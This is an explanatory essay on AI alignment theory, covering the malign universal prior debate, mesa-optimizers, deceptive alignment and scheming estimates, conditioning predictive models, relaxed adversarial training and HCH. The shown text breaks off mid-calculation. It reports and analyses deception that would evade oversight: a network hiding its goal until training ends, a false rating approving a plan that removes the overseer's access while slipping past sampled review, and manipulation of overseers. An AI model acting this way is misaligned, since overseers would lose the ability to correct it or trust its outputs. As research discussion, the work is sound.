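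Another objection is that agents with different aims would push predictions in different directions, so their effects would cancel out. Xu answers that agents in the simplest universe where anyone cares about a given decision may have most of the influence over it. Even if a hundred universes had equal influence, their agents could agree that each universe's agents will act with a probability of 1%, which gives each universe the same expected share. Simulating other worlds would also take enormous computing resources. Xu expects agents in some universes to have plenty, and a single use of those resources could bring influence over many worlds.

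### Comparing description lengths

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) gives the name Predictoria to the world that uses the prior and Adversaria to the world that tries to manipulate it. He quotes Wei Dai's comparison of their description lengths. In Dai's simplified case, both worlds are deterministic and have the same laws of physics but may have different starting conditions. Adversaria has colonised its universe and runs a trillion physical reconstructions of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments.

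Let K(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that describes *x*. A program that predicts Predictoria's observations needs three parts.

| Part of the program | Length for the real Predictoria | Length for one of Adversaria's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics, P | K(P) | K(P) |
| Starting conditions | K(starting conditions of Predictoria, given P) | K(starting conditions of Adversaria, given P) |
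| Location to read from | K(location of the planet, given the rest) | K(location of the simulation, given the rest) |

The laws of physics add the same length to both totals. Dai also treats the starting conditions as roughly equal in length, since each set only has to lead to a universe with life. The program doesn't have to describe Adversaria's computers, nanobots or intentions separately, because they all develop when it runs the physics forward. If locating a simulation takes about as many bits as locating the real planet, each simulation has roughly the same weight as the real planet, and a trillion of them greatly outweigh it.

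Dai acknowledges that this requires civilisations at Predictoria's stage to have a fair chance of becoming like Adversaria. He expects the number of simulations to make up for the civilisations that don't.

But running more simulations helps Adversaria less than their number suggests. Picking one item out of a trillion takes about 40 bits if nothing else distinguishes it, and 40 extra bits reduce each simulation's weight by a factor of about a trillion. More simulations help Adversaria only if they make up a larger share of the places that short descriptions pick out. Wyeth likewise said, in a reply to a commenter, that running a trillion simulations does not give Adversaria a trillion times the weight it would have with one.

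Whether Adversaria has any advantage also depends on the location. The honest program must specify a sensor on an inhabited planet rather than a point inside a star or a cloud of dust. Adversaria simulates only decision-makers, so most of that specification adds no bits to its description. Wyeth reduces the dispute to whether Adversaria's physics takes more bits to describe than Adversaria saves this way. He doesn't know, but he thinks the difference can't be large.

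Dai expected the simulations to keep their weight over time because Adversaria could stop a simulation after interfering and start another from an untouched copy of Predictoria's latest state. Wyeth points out that the program must also specify the moment of interference, and that few moments have short descriptions. At most about a million can be described in fewer than 20 bits. If nothing strange happens at these moments, Predictoria gradually learns that it is not in that kind of simulation. This could take many years, so it would do little to protect an early decision.

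### What an error bound allows

The guarantee that limits the total loss does not rule out serious manipulation. Suppose an honest hypothesis is 100 bits long, a malign one is 95 bits long, and both have predicted every observation correctly so far. The malign hypothesis is 5 bits shorter, so it has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight of the honest one. If all other hypotheses have negligible weight, it holds 32/33 of the total, or about 97%.

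Now the predictor has to forecast whether Hugh will approve of an irreversible action. The honest hypothesis gives approval a probability of 0, and the malign hypothesis gives it a probability of 1. The mixture gives it a probability of 32/33, or about 97%, so Arthur takes the action. If Hugh then enters his disapproval, the malign hypothesis loses all its weight and the predictor relies on the honest one from then on. The predictor's log loss on this forecast is log₂ 33, or about 5 bits, because the mixture gave disapproval a probability of 1/33.

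Under the guarantee, the mixture can lose up to 100 bits more than the honest hypothesis, so a loss of 5 bits is well within the limit. A predictor with further malign hypotheses, each suitably shorter, could make up to 19 mistakes of this size without exceeding the limit. Because the loss is measured in bits of surprise, a false forecast about an irreversible action may lose no more bits than one about lunch. A predictor that consulted Hugh whenever its leading hypotheses disagreed would avoid the mistake in this example.

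A malign hypothesis can also lie about events that never happen without being caught. If it predicts a very low rating for the best action, Arthur chooses another, and no observation exposes the lie unless Hugh rates the rejected action anyway. Hugh's ratings of rejected actions are therefore also important evidence about the predictor.

Two commenters on Wyeth's essay disagreed about this. One defended a computable version of the universal prior that gives equal weight to all programs up to a fixed length and limits their running time. It has a similar error bound. The number of extra errors it makes, compared with any efficient predictor among those programs, is at most the number of bits needed to describe that predictor. The commenter wanted a computable predictor that works well and thought the bound showed that this was one.

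The critic noted that a time limit would usually exclude our universe, because its physics takes too long to simulate. The search would then select programs that predict well, whether or not they describe the world. One of these could be another general prediction program with aims of its own. The defender thought the shortest way to implement a program would almost never be a general predictor that runs it. The critic thought a moderately complicated world could easily take more bits to describe than many kinds of predictor.

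The critic asked how anyone could know that such a predictor had no goals of its own, and the defender pointed to the error bounds. The critic answered that a malign program also has very low average error, can wait any length of time before lying, and can lie about choices that nobody will make. The critic offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how error bounds rule out such programs. The defender restated that the bound covers the total expected error over all the data.

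The 5-bit example supports the critic on this point. The bound limits how often a malign hypothesis can lie, but it does not prevent a single lie at the worst moment. The example also does not show that any malign hypothesis is shorter than the honest one. If their lengths were reversed, the honest hypothesis would have 97% of the weight and the lie would probably fail. The defender also acknowledged that the bound assumes programs can only output predictions, whereas real programs might try to trick the hardware they run on.

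### Whether simulated agents could control the output

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, challenged a different step of Christiano's argument in 2021. He accepted that a short program could produce a civilisation, but denied that the civilisation could deliberately control what the program prints.

He considered a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, that simulates a universe on its work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. The inhabitants exist only on the work tapes, which the output tape does not affect, so they can never observe what the machine has written. For every machine that prints a 1 in some situation, an equally simple machine simulates the same universe and prints a 0. Even if the inhabitants put a message in the most conspicuous place in their universe, they could not know whether the machine would print it or its opposite.

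The inhabitants' only clue is that their universe is still running, which suggests that if somebody is using it to make predictions, those predictions have been correct. Cohen concluded that they should therefore carry on as normal. To manipulate the outer world, they would have to give up their own continued simulation for a small chance of changing somebody else's decision, and few of their fellow citizens would support that.

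Christiano replied with a story in which our own descendants make the attempt. They discover that a Turing machine with 22 states can generate the laws of physics. They devote a billion billion years of effort, a tiny share of their resources, to working out who might use such a machine for prediction and how that person would read its output. They then write their message everywhere it might be read, including in unprecedented high-energy experiments, star-sized structures and vast numbers of cameras, but never find out whether any of this works.

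Christiano claimed that an honest program faces an even harder problem, because it must extract data from an ordinary camera built by someone who knew nothing about the underlying machine. For illustration, he supposed that a fraction 2^−1000 of all rules for extracting data would read one particular camera, while a fraction 2^−600 would read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilisation could control. The civilisation's message would then have 2^400 times the weight of the camera's data.

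Cohen answered with the example of a machine that has 10 states, one input tape and two work tapes. Each of its 80 output instructions can print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing, so the inhabitants face 3⁸⁰ possible output rules. They would need about 127 bits to identify the right one, and being more intelligent wouldn't give them that information. Christiano thought they didn't need to identify it, because they could ignore the rules they couldn't influence and satisfy many of the others at once.

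The two also disagreed about what simulated agents would want to do. Christiano suggested that a civilisation could randomly decide, with 1% probability, to make the attempt, which would reduce its program's weight by only about 7 bits. Cohen objected that goal-directed agents don't normally choose projects at random. Their program loses more weight each time the story requires them to do something unlikely, and he thought these losses added up.

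Cohen also replied to the anthropic update that if it helps so much to consider only sensors that guide important decisions, a short program could apply this restriction directly. The program would gain the same advantage as the civilisation and would never act against its users. Christiano answered that such a program would have to describe the universal prior in its own code, which takes far more bits than describing a universe in which agents evolve and work out the prior themselves. Cohen thought the evolved agents would face the same overhead, but he accepted that intuitions could reasonably differ. Settling the question would require comparing the lengths of two programs that nobody knows how to write.

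### Influencing a prior that nobody can compute

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a difficulty that applies even if agents know exactly how to control their output. Nobody inside a computable universe can compute the universal prior, so agents there can only simulate people who use a computable approximation of it.

People who need answers soon would choose an approximation that favours fast programs. A program that simulates an entire universe and waits for life to evolve before making a prediction is extremely slow, so it would have little weight in such an approximation. The agents therefore have little influence over the practical approximations they can reason about, and although they can influence the universal prior, they cannot reason about it well enough to use that influence.

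The agents would also struggle to keep up with events. They would have to simulate someone whose predictor is simulating the agents. Computing irrelevant galaxies and programs slows each layer, so the innermost copy of the agents falls far behind the agents themselves. The agents would have sent any particular bit of their output long before they saw the predictor read it.

A critic replied that people often influence processes they cannot reproduce. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust, and adjust their advice accordingly, without reproducing the government or the other nine experts. Algorithms for the same task can also differ enormously in speed, so a hypothesis may contain a more efficient method of prediction than the system testing it. The critic accepted that a predictor with no wasted computation would be safe from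 such hypotheses, because none could predict better than the alternatives, but real predictors are rarely that efficient.

Other commenters pointed out that a machine can approximate the universal prior ever more closely by running more programs for longer, and that agents could reason about that machine instead. nostalgebraist answered that no computation can determine how close the approximation is at any stage.

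The objection is strongest against slow programs that contain whole universes. It does not rule out a compact, fast program with its own aims, and that possibility raises similar questions about neural network predictors.

### A simpler argument about simulations

A 2024 essay claimed that the malign-prior argument is a special case of a simpler one about simulations. If an AI has good reason to believe that powerful agents want to simulate beings in its position, it should seriously consider that it may be in one of their simulations, whatever prior it uses. It might then act to please the simulators. The AI in Christiano's simulation attack reasons in much the same way when it comes to doubt whether it is consulting its real user.

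On this view, the universal prior is not necessarily wrong. Wyeth used to think something related: if good reasoning gives weight to simulators who might interfere, people should worry about them too, so the argument doesn't describe an attack on the prior. Conversations at a conference on agent foundations, especially with the researcher Sam Eisenstat, partly changed his mind.

He now thinks the universal prior leaves out something people know, which is that anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it. Without this assumption, an honest program needs extra bits to specify why its data come from a robot's sensor and not from the middle of a star. A hypothesis that describes a universe full of agents who seek out predictors can account for this in fewer bits. The prior may therefore give the malign hypothesis more weight than a reasonable person would.

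Wyeth compares this to an argument for the existence of God. In that argument, it would be surprising to find oneself a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking creator wanted such beings to exist, and one had better do what the creator wants. He had assumed that the universal prior would give this reasoning little weight because adding a creator makes the hypothesis more complicated. He now believes the prior would give it more weight than people might.

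One commenter on Wyeth's essay doubted that the AI could use a simulation hypothesis to decide how to act, because simulators might want anything and the AI would learn nothing about their values just from being in a simulation. Wyeth agreed that many rival simulators would be hard to predict. But he argued that a single simulator would have particular values, and that even a large group might share some preferences that pushed predictions in the same direction.

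Another commenter suggested that a better decision theory would protect the AI. If the simulators only simulate agents who give in, the AI can adopt a policy of never giving in, and they will have no reason to simulate it. A critic answered that the AI needs a model of its situation before it can apply any such policy, and a malign hypothesis may already have corrupted that model. The AI sees only that its world-model now predicts a terrible result for most of its options. It has no separate viewpoint from which to judge that its beliefs have been manipulated. If the model predicts approval, Arthur would see only a high forecast of Hugh's rating.

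Experience may eventually correct these beliefs. Wyeth notes that an AI gets evidence against a promise when the reward fails to arrive. A threat can stay credible for longer, because an AI that always obeys never sees whether the punishment would have followed. A commenter replied that the AI may discover a broken promise too late, if it has already handed over its power in exchange for the reward.

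### Wyeth's demands on the attackers

Wyeth now thinks that the argument contains no obvious logical flaw, but that it asks a great deal of Adversaria:

- Adversaria must have a short description.
- Intelligent life must evolve there. If the program has to describe intelligence directly, it could use the same description to locate the predictor in Predictoria and leave Adversaria out.
- Life must probably evolve fairly quickly, because a very late moment in Adversaria's history may take many bits to specify.
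- Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They must have enough computing power to run the simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with other universes that are trying to do the same thing. Since none of them can compute the universal prior, they may find it hard to reason about each other.

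Predictoria must be computable, and preferably simple, or Adversaria would have to run far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants, or their AI, must also be able to reason about Adversaria well enough for the threat of interference to affect what they do.

Xu had answered the objection about late moments by pointing out that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. A short program can therefore specify some very late moments, but agents must also be sending useful data at those moments. Wyeth was not persuaded by simple solutions because he thought they tended to require the program to describe intelligence directly.

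Even if all the conditions hold, Wyeth doesn't expect Adversaria to start with much more weight than the alternatives, and it loses weight as time passes without interference. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. No robot in our universe could run the exact calculation, and he leaves open whether the argument applies to the approximations that a robot could use.

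## Goal-directed behaviour inside a trained predictor

In practice, engineers who wanted to forecast the ratings of Hugh, the overseer, would train a neural network instead of weighing every possible program. A neural network is a fixed calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Gradient descent adjusts these weights until the network's forecasts are close to Hugh's actual ratings. The procedure includes no instruction to pursue a goal, but it could still produce a network that pursues one if doing so makes its forecasts accurate.

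### Networks that run a search of their own

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms for this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through settings of the weights. If the network it produces also runs a search, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*, with "mesa" chosen as the opposite of "meta". Programmers write the *base objective*, which gradient descent uses to choose between networks. The network chooses between outputs using its *mesa-objective*, which is whatever objective happened to make it perform well in training.

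A trained network is a mesa-optimizer if the computation it performs is a search, and its behaviour alone isn't enough to tell whether it is one. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, because its designer did the searching earlier. The term describes the whole network rather than a smaller agent inside it.

The two objectives can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour afterwards. In the paper's example, an AI learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with a blue door and a red object.

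A predictor of Hugh's ratings could have the same ambiguity. One network might aim to match what Hugh thinks, while another aims to make its forecast match whatever rating is eventually recorded. The two are indistinguishable on past ratings because no forecast can change a rating Hugh has already entered. Once deployed, the second network could favour forecasts that influence the recorded rating.

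### Deceptive alignment

More varied training data can often correct a network that has learned to look for red things. Hubinger and his co-authors worried most about *deceptive alignment*, which this method would not correct. A deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer understands the base objective but scores well on it only to keep gradient descent from changing the mesa-optimizer's own objective.

A robot on a small grid illustrates the incentive. The programmers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. It makes five runs, and the programmers can modify it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its objective and it goes to A on the other four, so it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it reaches B three times. Waiting until training ends gets the robot to B more often whenever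 more than one run remains.

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this behaviour, and a predictor of ratings would not obviously meet them all. The mesa-objective must extend beyond the next change to the weights. Ordinary training on ratings scores each forecast separately and gives no credit for making one forecast worse to gain something later, so it doesn't directly encourage such an objective. The network must also represent that training is selecting it for some purpose. The descriptions of Arthur's possible actions could supply that information, since many would concern Arthur itself.

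Finally, the network must expect the threat of modification to end. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, keeps learning from Hugh's ratings for as long as it runs, so training has no fixed end date. But a single false rating could end training if it led Arthur to take an action that gave somebody else control of the record.

Suppose a network has matched all 100,000 ratings Hugh has entered. It then rates a plan that would remove Hugh's access to the system. Hugh would rate the plan 0, but the network outputs 1. If Hugh reviews a random 1% of decisions before Arthur acts, the plan has a 99% chance of going through. As with a malign hypothesis, Hugh could not have foreseen this from the 100,000 correct ratings. Reviewing every action that could be irreversible would stop this plan, as long as the network isn't used to identify those actions.

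Once a network behaves this way, training puts little pressure on its mesa-objective to change, because the objective no longer affects the outputs that gradient descent scores. The objective is described as crystallising.

Extra training data might prevent this if it came early enough, but complicated objectives are hard to single out. If gradient descent reaches short objectives more easily, an objective that takes 20 bits to describe competes with about a million shorter ones, and one that takes 40 bits competes with about a trillion. A well-chosen example can rule out half of them, so the number of examples needed doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of competing objectives. But examples can't rule out an objective that produces Hugh's answer on all of them.

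### A prior that nobody chose

Many settings of the weights fit any finite set of ratings equally well. Which one gradient descent reaches depends on the network's structure, its starting weights and the training procedure. Together these act as a prior, because they favour some explanations of Hugh's ratings before he has given any. Engineers choose them because they make training work, and nobody checks whether a thoughtful person would favour the same explanations.

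Christiano argued in a 2020 essay that this is a safety problem. A thoughtful person can rule out many hypotheses before seeing any data, and a prior that cannot do so wastes most of its weight on them. If training produces a process inside the network that reasons about which hypotheses are plausible, that process may have a much better prior than the training procedure itself.

Suppose, with invented figures, that explaining Hugh's ratings directly takes 1,000 bits under the network's prior. Specifying a reasoning process takes 300 bits, and using it to explain the ratings takes only 500 more, because the process starts from better assumptions. This indirect explanation is 200 bits shorter, so the prior strongly favours it. The network's predictions in new situations then depend on what the reasoning process is trying to do. This resembles the malign-prior argument but doesn't require a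 simulated civilisation.

Christiano was unsure how serious the problem would be in practice, but he saw a reasonable chance that it would cause trouble. He wanted to give the original system a prior so good that no process inside it could do better, which would remove the advantage of the indirect explanation.

Critics doubt the analogy with searching over programs. Gradient descent adjusts a calculation of fixed size and running time, and does not compare short programs with long ones. A reasoning process would have to fit inside that calculation and leave room for all the other information about Hugh that the network needs. These requirements are missing from the invented example, and they could easily add more than 200 bits.

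### The dispute over likelihood

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) estimated about a 25% chance that training would produce a *schemer*, an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. His estimate assumes that the AI is coherently goal-directed, understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than humans and has learned from varied, lengthy tasks in the real world. It therefore doesn't apply directly to a network that only forecasts ratings.

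A counting argument gives one reason to expect schemers. An honest predictor needs a fairly specific goal, such as matching Hugh's judgement. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals would give it a reason to do well in training. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest predictors. A related argument is that, with so many goals available to a schemer, training can settle on a very simple one.

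Carlsmith thought the gain in simplicity from scheming was probably small. Schemers and honest models both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer can be simpler only in the instruction specifying which concept to pursue. It also has to work out why performing well serves its goal and keep checking for chances to act, and he guessed that the burden of this extra reasoning would substantially outweigh the gain in simplicity. Designers could increase that burden by giving the model less time to reason. He also questioned whether performing well in training would protect the hidden goal, since training keeps altering the weights and may change the goal anyway.

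Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. They describe a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. There are 100 million possible pairs, and almost every function that fits the 992 examples gives wrong answers for most of the rest. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to memorise the examples and fail on new ones, but it learned to add.

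Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fail in this way, scoring almost perfectly on their training examples and close to random guessing on new ones. The weights of these networks were often near those of networks that generalise well, yet ordinary training did not produce them. Belrose and Pope concluded that it is a mistake to treat all possible networks as equally likely. They also denied that a network must have a goal separate from its patterns of behaviour, and put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less.

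Hubinger and others answered that we should count weight settings, not functions. In a network with 30 on-off switches, a rule that depends on only ten of them leaves 20 free, so about a million settings implement it, while only one setting implements a rule that depends on all 30. Counting settings therefore favours simple rules and correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

One commenter argued that this count still favours schemers, because a design that leaves the goal open has more free switches than one that specifies a helpful goal. A schemer also needs switches for planning a deception, but the commenter thought that anyone discussing a powerful AI had already assumed it could plan. Discussing a predictor of ratings doesn't require that assumption, although the predictor may need a similar ability in order to predict Hugh, who makes plans himself.

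The 2026 essay *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* traces the disagreement to the word "random". It uses a puzzle that asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. A "random goal" is likewise undefined until someone specifies how training selects it.

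A commenter replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share under almost any method of selection. The essay's author answered that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author agreed that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how training works. On that view, counting alone gives little support to either 25% or 0.1%.

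Training a network to predict may carry less risk of deception than training it to serve people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that deception has an advantage only when the intended goal is complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a network that already understands the world. "Predict the next observation" is close to the simplest possible goal, so a deceptive network's own goal would be little or no simpler.

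In Arthur's case, this reassurance depends on which prediction the designers want. Forecasting the number Hugh will type tomorrow is a simple goal, and the forecast can be checked. Hugh's reflective approval is the number he would give after long thought, but he will never do that thinking. The network must extend its representation of "Hugh's rating" to this hypothetical case, and several extensions fit the data equally well. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that predictions about hypothetical people make deception easier, because nobody can compare them with the truth.

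By 2024 Hubinger expected experiments to settle more of this dispute than theory would. Researchers can deliberately train a hidden objective into a model, then measure whether further training removes it and whether auditors who don't know the objective can find it. These experiments provide direct evidence about how well such an objective would survive and how easily people could detect it, but much less evidence about how often ordinary training would create one, because the researchers put it there themselves.

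### Predicting an AI instead of Hugh

A predictor with no aims of its own can still pass on the aims of something it predicts. Suppose the designers have a network predict what Hugh would write after ten years of thought. A good forecast has to account for events in those ten years, which may include the development of advanced AI. Hugh might give the question to an AI, or an AI might deceive him. In either case, the network would best predict his answer by imitating that AI.

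The 2023 paper analyses this problem for language models, treating them as predictors of the text that people might collect from the world. The model uses a prompt as evidence about what kind of world would contain that text, then predicts what would come next. The better the requested text, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. The date also matters, since an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from human players in 1990 but from a machine in 2022. In an example from the paper, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI that ended by naming an AI writer as its author. The paper cautions that the model's later training may have biased it towards that answer.

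Let *h* be the probability that people produce the requested document as the designers intend, and *m* the probability that a malign AI already exists and would forge it. If no other explanation matters, the predictor attributes the document to the malign AI with probability *m*/(*m* + *h*). Suppose *m* is 0.1%. This probability is then about 1% if people have a 10% chance of producing the document, but about 91% if they have only a 0.01% chance. This matters even if the network isn't superintelligent, because a human researcher who did their best to imitate a malign superintelligence would also be a dangerous adviser.

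The proposed remedies try to raise *h* or lower *m*:

- **Describing a world with less AI.** The designers could ask what researchers would write after a war or disaster had destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But such events are unlikely, which lowers *h*, and a malign AI that already exists could fake the evidence for them.
- **Using only old data.** A network that knows only the world before advanced AI gives *m* a lower value, but it also knows less and can answer fewer questions.
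- **Removing text written by AI.** The network might learn never to predict such text. Some would probably get past the filter, and a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wanted.
- **Describing a world with safe AI.** The designers would need a good idea of what makes an AI safe, and in that case they might build it directly.
- **Accepting only proofs that a computer can check.** Few useful answers take this form, and Hugh's approval is not one of them.

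Another remedy is to divide the work into many short tasks, each of which people could plausibly complete. Hubinger and colleagues warn that it isn't safe to start one task from the results of another, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is even less likely to have a human author than the same research appearing after a year. They think this rules out most methods that build long reasoning from short steps, which would include HCH, Christiano's idealised tree of consultations. Running the tasks in parallel avoids this problem, but if the model has an independent 1% chance of imitating a malign AI on each task, it will do so on an average of one task in a hundred.

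Finally, the authors suggest asking the model for less. They doubt that any of these methods can safely obtain work beyond what some conceivable human society could produce. Christiano's decision to give the imagined Hugh only a few hours fits this advice, because a few hours of human thought are easy to explain without an AI. The drawback is that Hugh's judgement improves less than it would over years.

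A forecast can also change what it describes. If a network predicts that a share price will fall, investors may sell and cause the fall. If Hugh sees the predicted rating before he enters his own, it may influence his. A network that takes such effects into account could choose whichever forecast is most likely to make itself true. The designers can instead ask the network to predict what Hugh would say if a random draw had prevented everyone from seeing the forecast. Hubinger and colleagues think this helps but is not enough, because other AIs might predict the forecast and act on it.

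### Inspecting the network

Testing cannot rule out a deceptive network, because such a network gives the right answers in tests. The 2023 paper therefore relies partly on methods for examining what a network computes. In principle, an inspector could find that a network is calculating how a rating would affect the network's own future, which an honest predictor of Hugh's opinion does not need to do. The inspector would have to recognise that calculation among billions of weights.

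Inspection could also improve training. In ordinary adversarial training, testers search for inputs on which a network fails and train it to do better on them. This doesn't work for situations testers can describe but not construct. For example, they can write "Hugh has permanently lost control of the system", but they can't fabricate all the evidence that would accompany it.

Christiano proposed *relaxed adversarial training* for such cases, and Hubinger later applied it to mesa-optimizers. Testers describe a class of inputs instead of supplying an actual input. An overseer with tools for examining the network estimates how likely the network is to behave unacceptably on inputs of that class. Training reduces this estimate, which can lower the risk before any such input arrives. If a class makes up one in a million queries and the network would fail on half of them, the class contributes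 a risk of one in two million per query.

The method depends on the estimate. If the estimate is too low for some class of inputs, training will leave the fault in place. Training could also make the network's calculation look harmless to the overseer without changing its behaviour. This is a form of Turner's objection to optimising against a grader.

### Whether an AI should model people at all

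Inspection may be especially difficult when a network is supposed to understand people. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher and co-author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, debated this with Rohin Shah in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021). Garrabrant thought it plausible that a very capable AI would be much easier to align if it worked only on a subject like physics and did not model people.

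He worried that an inspector could not tell whether an AI was modelling people in order to manipulate them or in order to follow their guidance. He saw no hope of making that distinction, though he thought that with 20 years of effort researchers might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. He did not mean that an AI that models people is likely to turn suddenly into one that manipulates them.

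Shah was more optimistic about oversight but agreed that it becomes harder when the task is close to manipulation. He argued that how much an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task. For example, an AI could learn physics from human feedback without learning much about the humans who gave it.

Garrabrant replied that safety methods such as amplification ask people to judge how an AI reasons as well as what it concludes. Shah accepted that this feedback probably gives the AI a good deal of information about people. Feedback on results alone would give it less, but he thought that dropping feedback on reasoning would largely defeat the purpose of those methods.

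Garrabrant wanted more research on AI that does not model people, partly because few researchers were working on it and he saw a small but real chance that such systems would be enough. Shah thought this approach was much less likely to succeed and wanted more work on oversight, although he preferred using AI for physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

An approval-directed agent is an awkward case for both of them. By Shah's own criterion, its predictor will learn a great deal about people, because its task is to predict a person. Restricting the agent, Arthur, to physics would narrow what the predictor needs to know about Hugh, the overseer, perhaps to how he judges an experiment. But predicting his considered opinion of any plan requires a model of what persuades him, and a search for ways to mislead him would need the same model.

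## How corruption could spread through simulated deliberation

The deliberation that the predictor simulates can go wrong and produce a bad rating, even if the predictor has no aims of its own and nobody shows it a misleading input. Thinking longer lets the simulated Hugh discover more, but also gives him more chances to reach conclusions the real Hugh would reject.

### One person who thinks for a very long time

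Christiano limited the simulated Hugh to a few hours of ordinary thought partly because very long reflection might change what Hugh cares about. After ten thousand years in a virtual room, Hugh might care little about a world he had not seen since he entered. If he correctly concluded that he was in a simulation, his rating might depend on his guesses about who was running it and what they wanted.

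A short limit also means the designers don't have to decide when reflection has finished. Christiano's 2012 formalisation, which set no limit, relied on Hugh thinking until his views had more or less settled. In a later debate about how to infer people's values, Christiano suggested that people have conflicting preferences, which change depending on the path their thinking takes. If so, two copies of Hugh who start with different books might settle on different views, and there may be no fact about which copy went astray. There would be such a fact if, as Christiano's opponent believed, people have real values, which they pursue imperfectly and which a good enough observer could recover.

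### Which changes of mind count as legitimate

Reflection is supposed to change Hugh's mind where he was wrong, so a change of mind is not in itself a sign of corruption. One commenter pointed out that people also take on new values whenever they join a new group, and seldom regret it. The comment was about a thought experiment in which a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz.

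*Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, tries to say which changes deserve trust. It starts from *endorsement*. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about a claim X if her own probability for X, given that Bob's is *p*, is also *p*:

P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = *p*) = *p*

A principle named after the philosopher Bas van Fraassen requires rational people to endorse their own future opinions. The essay considers this unrealistic because people forget things and think badly when they are drunk, exhausted or dreaming. Nobody should defer to their opinion a year from now about what they ate yesterday, for example. Endorsement is also a poor search target, because an AI that looked for whatever Hugh would endorse most strongly would probably find a flaw in how he decides what to trust.

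The essay therefore uses *legitimacy* to mean reasoning that really is good, the ideal that endorsement aims at. The difference between legitimacy and endorsement matters for an AI that endorses all its future beliefs, whatever produces them. If this AI predicts that people will train it on Wednesday to believe it should have shut down on Tuesday, it shuts down on Tuesday. But it may well also manipulate those people into approving of the manipulation, if it can. A simulated Hugh has the same weakness if his own later opinion is the only test of his changes of mind, because someone converted by a bad argument may sincerely be glad to have heard it.

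The essay lists dozens of features that make reasoning more trustworthy, rather than giving a short definition of legitimacy. For example, the assumptions are few and widely shared, the argument survives attempts to refute it, nobody was aiming at a particular conclusion, and no equally good argument supports the opposite. Designers could check a simulated Hugh's reasoning for some of these features by running him several times from different starting material and comparing his conclusions.

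The essay's hope is that a system with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would work with people to improve that idea. It concedes that a system that rules out many ways of manipulating people but misses a few could easily be catastrophic. One commenter doubted that this process would converge on one answer, since people have conflicting ideas of what is legitimate. Another proposed letting part of a system explore dangerous ideas while keeping them away from the parts they could harm, which is easier if the deliberation is divided into parts.

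### A tree of people who each think briefly

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagines that Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described the idea behind this, which is that one model of a good answer is what a person would say with more thought and resources.

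Building HCH up in levels makes its definition precise. HCH₀ is Hugh answering alone. HCHₙ is Hugh answering with the help of HCHₙ₋₁, which he can ask as many sub-questions as he likes. HCH is the limit as *n* grows. Christiano considered this the best available specification of a person's enlightened judgement, although he said it had plenty of problems. It also gives some meaning to "a human thinking for 10,000 years", which he thought was otherwise unclear.

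A reader asked how the process could end, since if Hugh always asks the machine, he never does any work. Another reader answered with the example of a mathematical conjecture. Hugh can't prove it, but he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks the machine for each one. The copy who receives A needs three smaller lemmas. The copy who receives the first of those proves it and sends back the proof. The process ends as long as each copy asks easier questions than the one it received.

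Somebody asked Christiano what such a tree could achieve if it had ten levels and each person had one day and ten sub-questions. He guessed that it might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, but said that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The questioner pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

The tree reduces the danger of drift because no copy of Hugh thinks for longer than a day, but it makes the messages between copies matter much more.

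### Approximating the tree with a trained model

Nobody can run a tree of people for every question, so Christiano's training programme builds the tree one level at a time. Engineers first train a model to answer questions as Hugh does alone. They then *amplify* this model by letting Hugh answer harder questions with several copies of it as assistants. Next they *distil* the arrangement by training a second model to give the answers that Hugh and his assistants gave. Copies of the second model become Hugh's assistants in the following round.

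If each step works perfectly, the first model matches HCH₀, the second HCH₁ and the eleventh HCH₁₀. The saving is enormous. Suppose Hugh always asks three sub-questions. A tree with ten levels below the root then contains

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573

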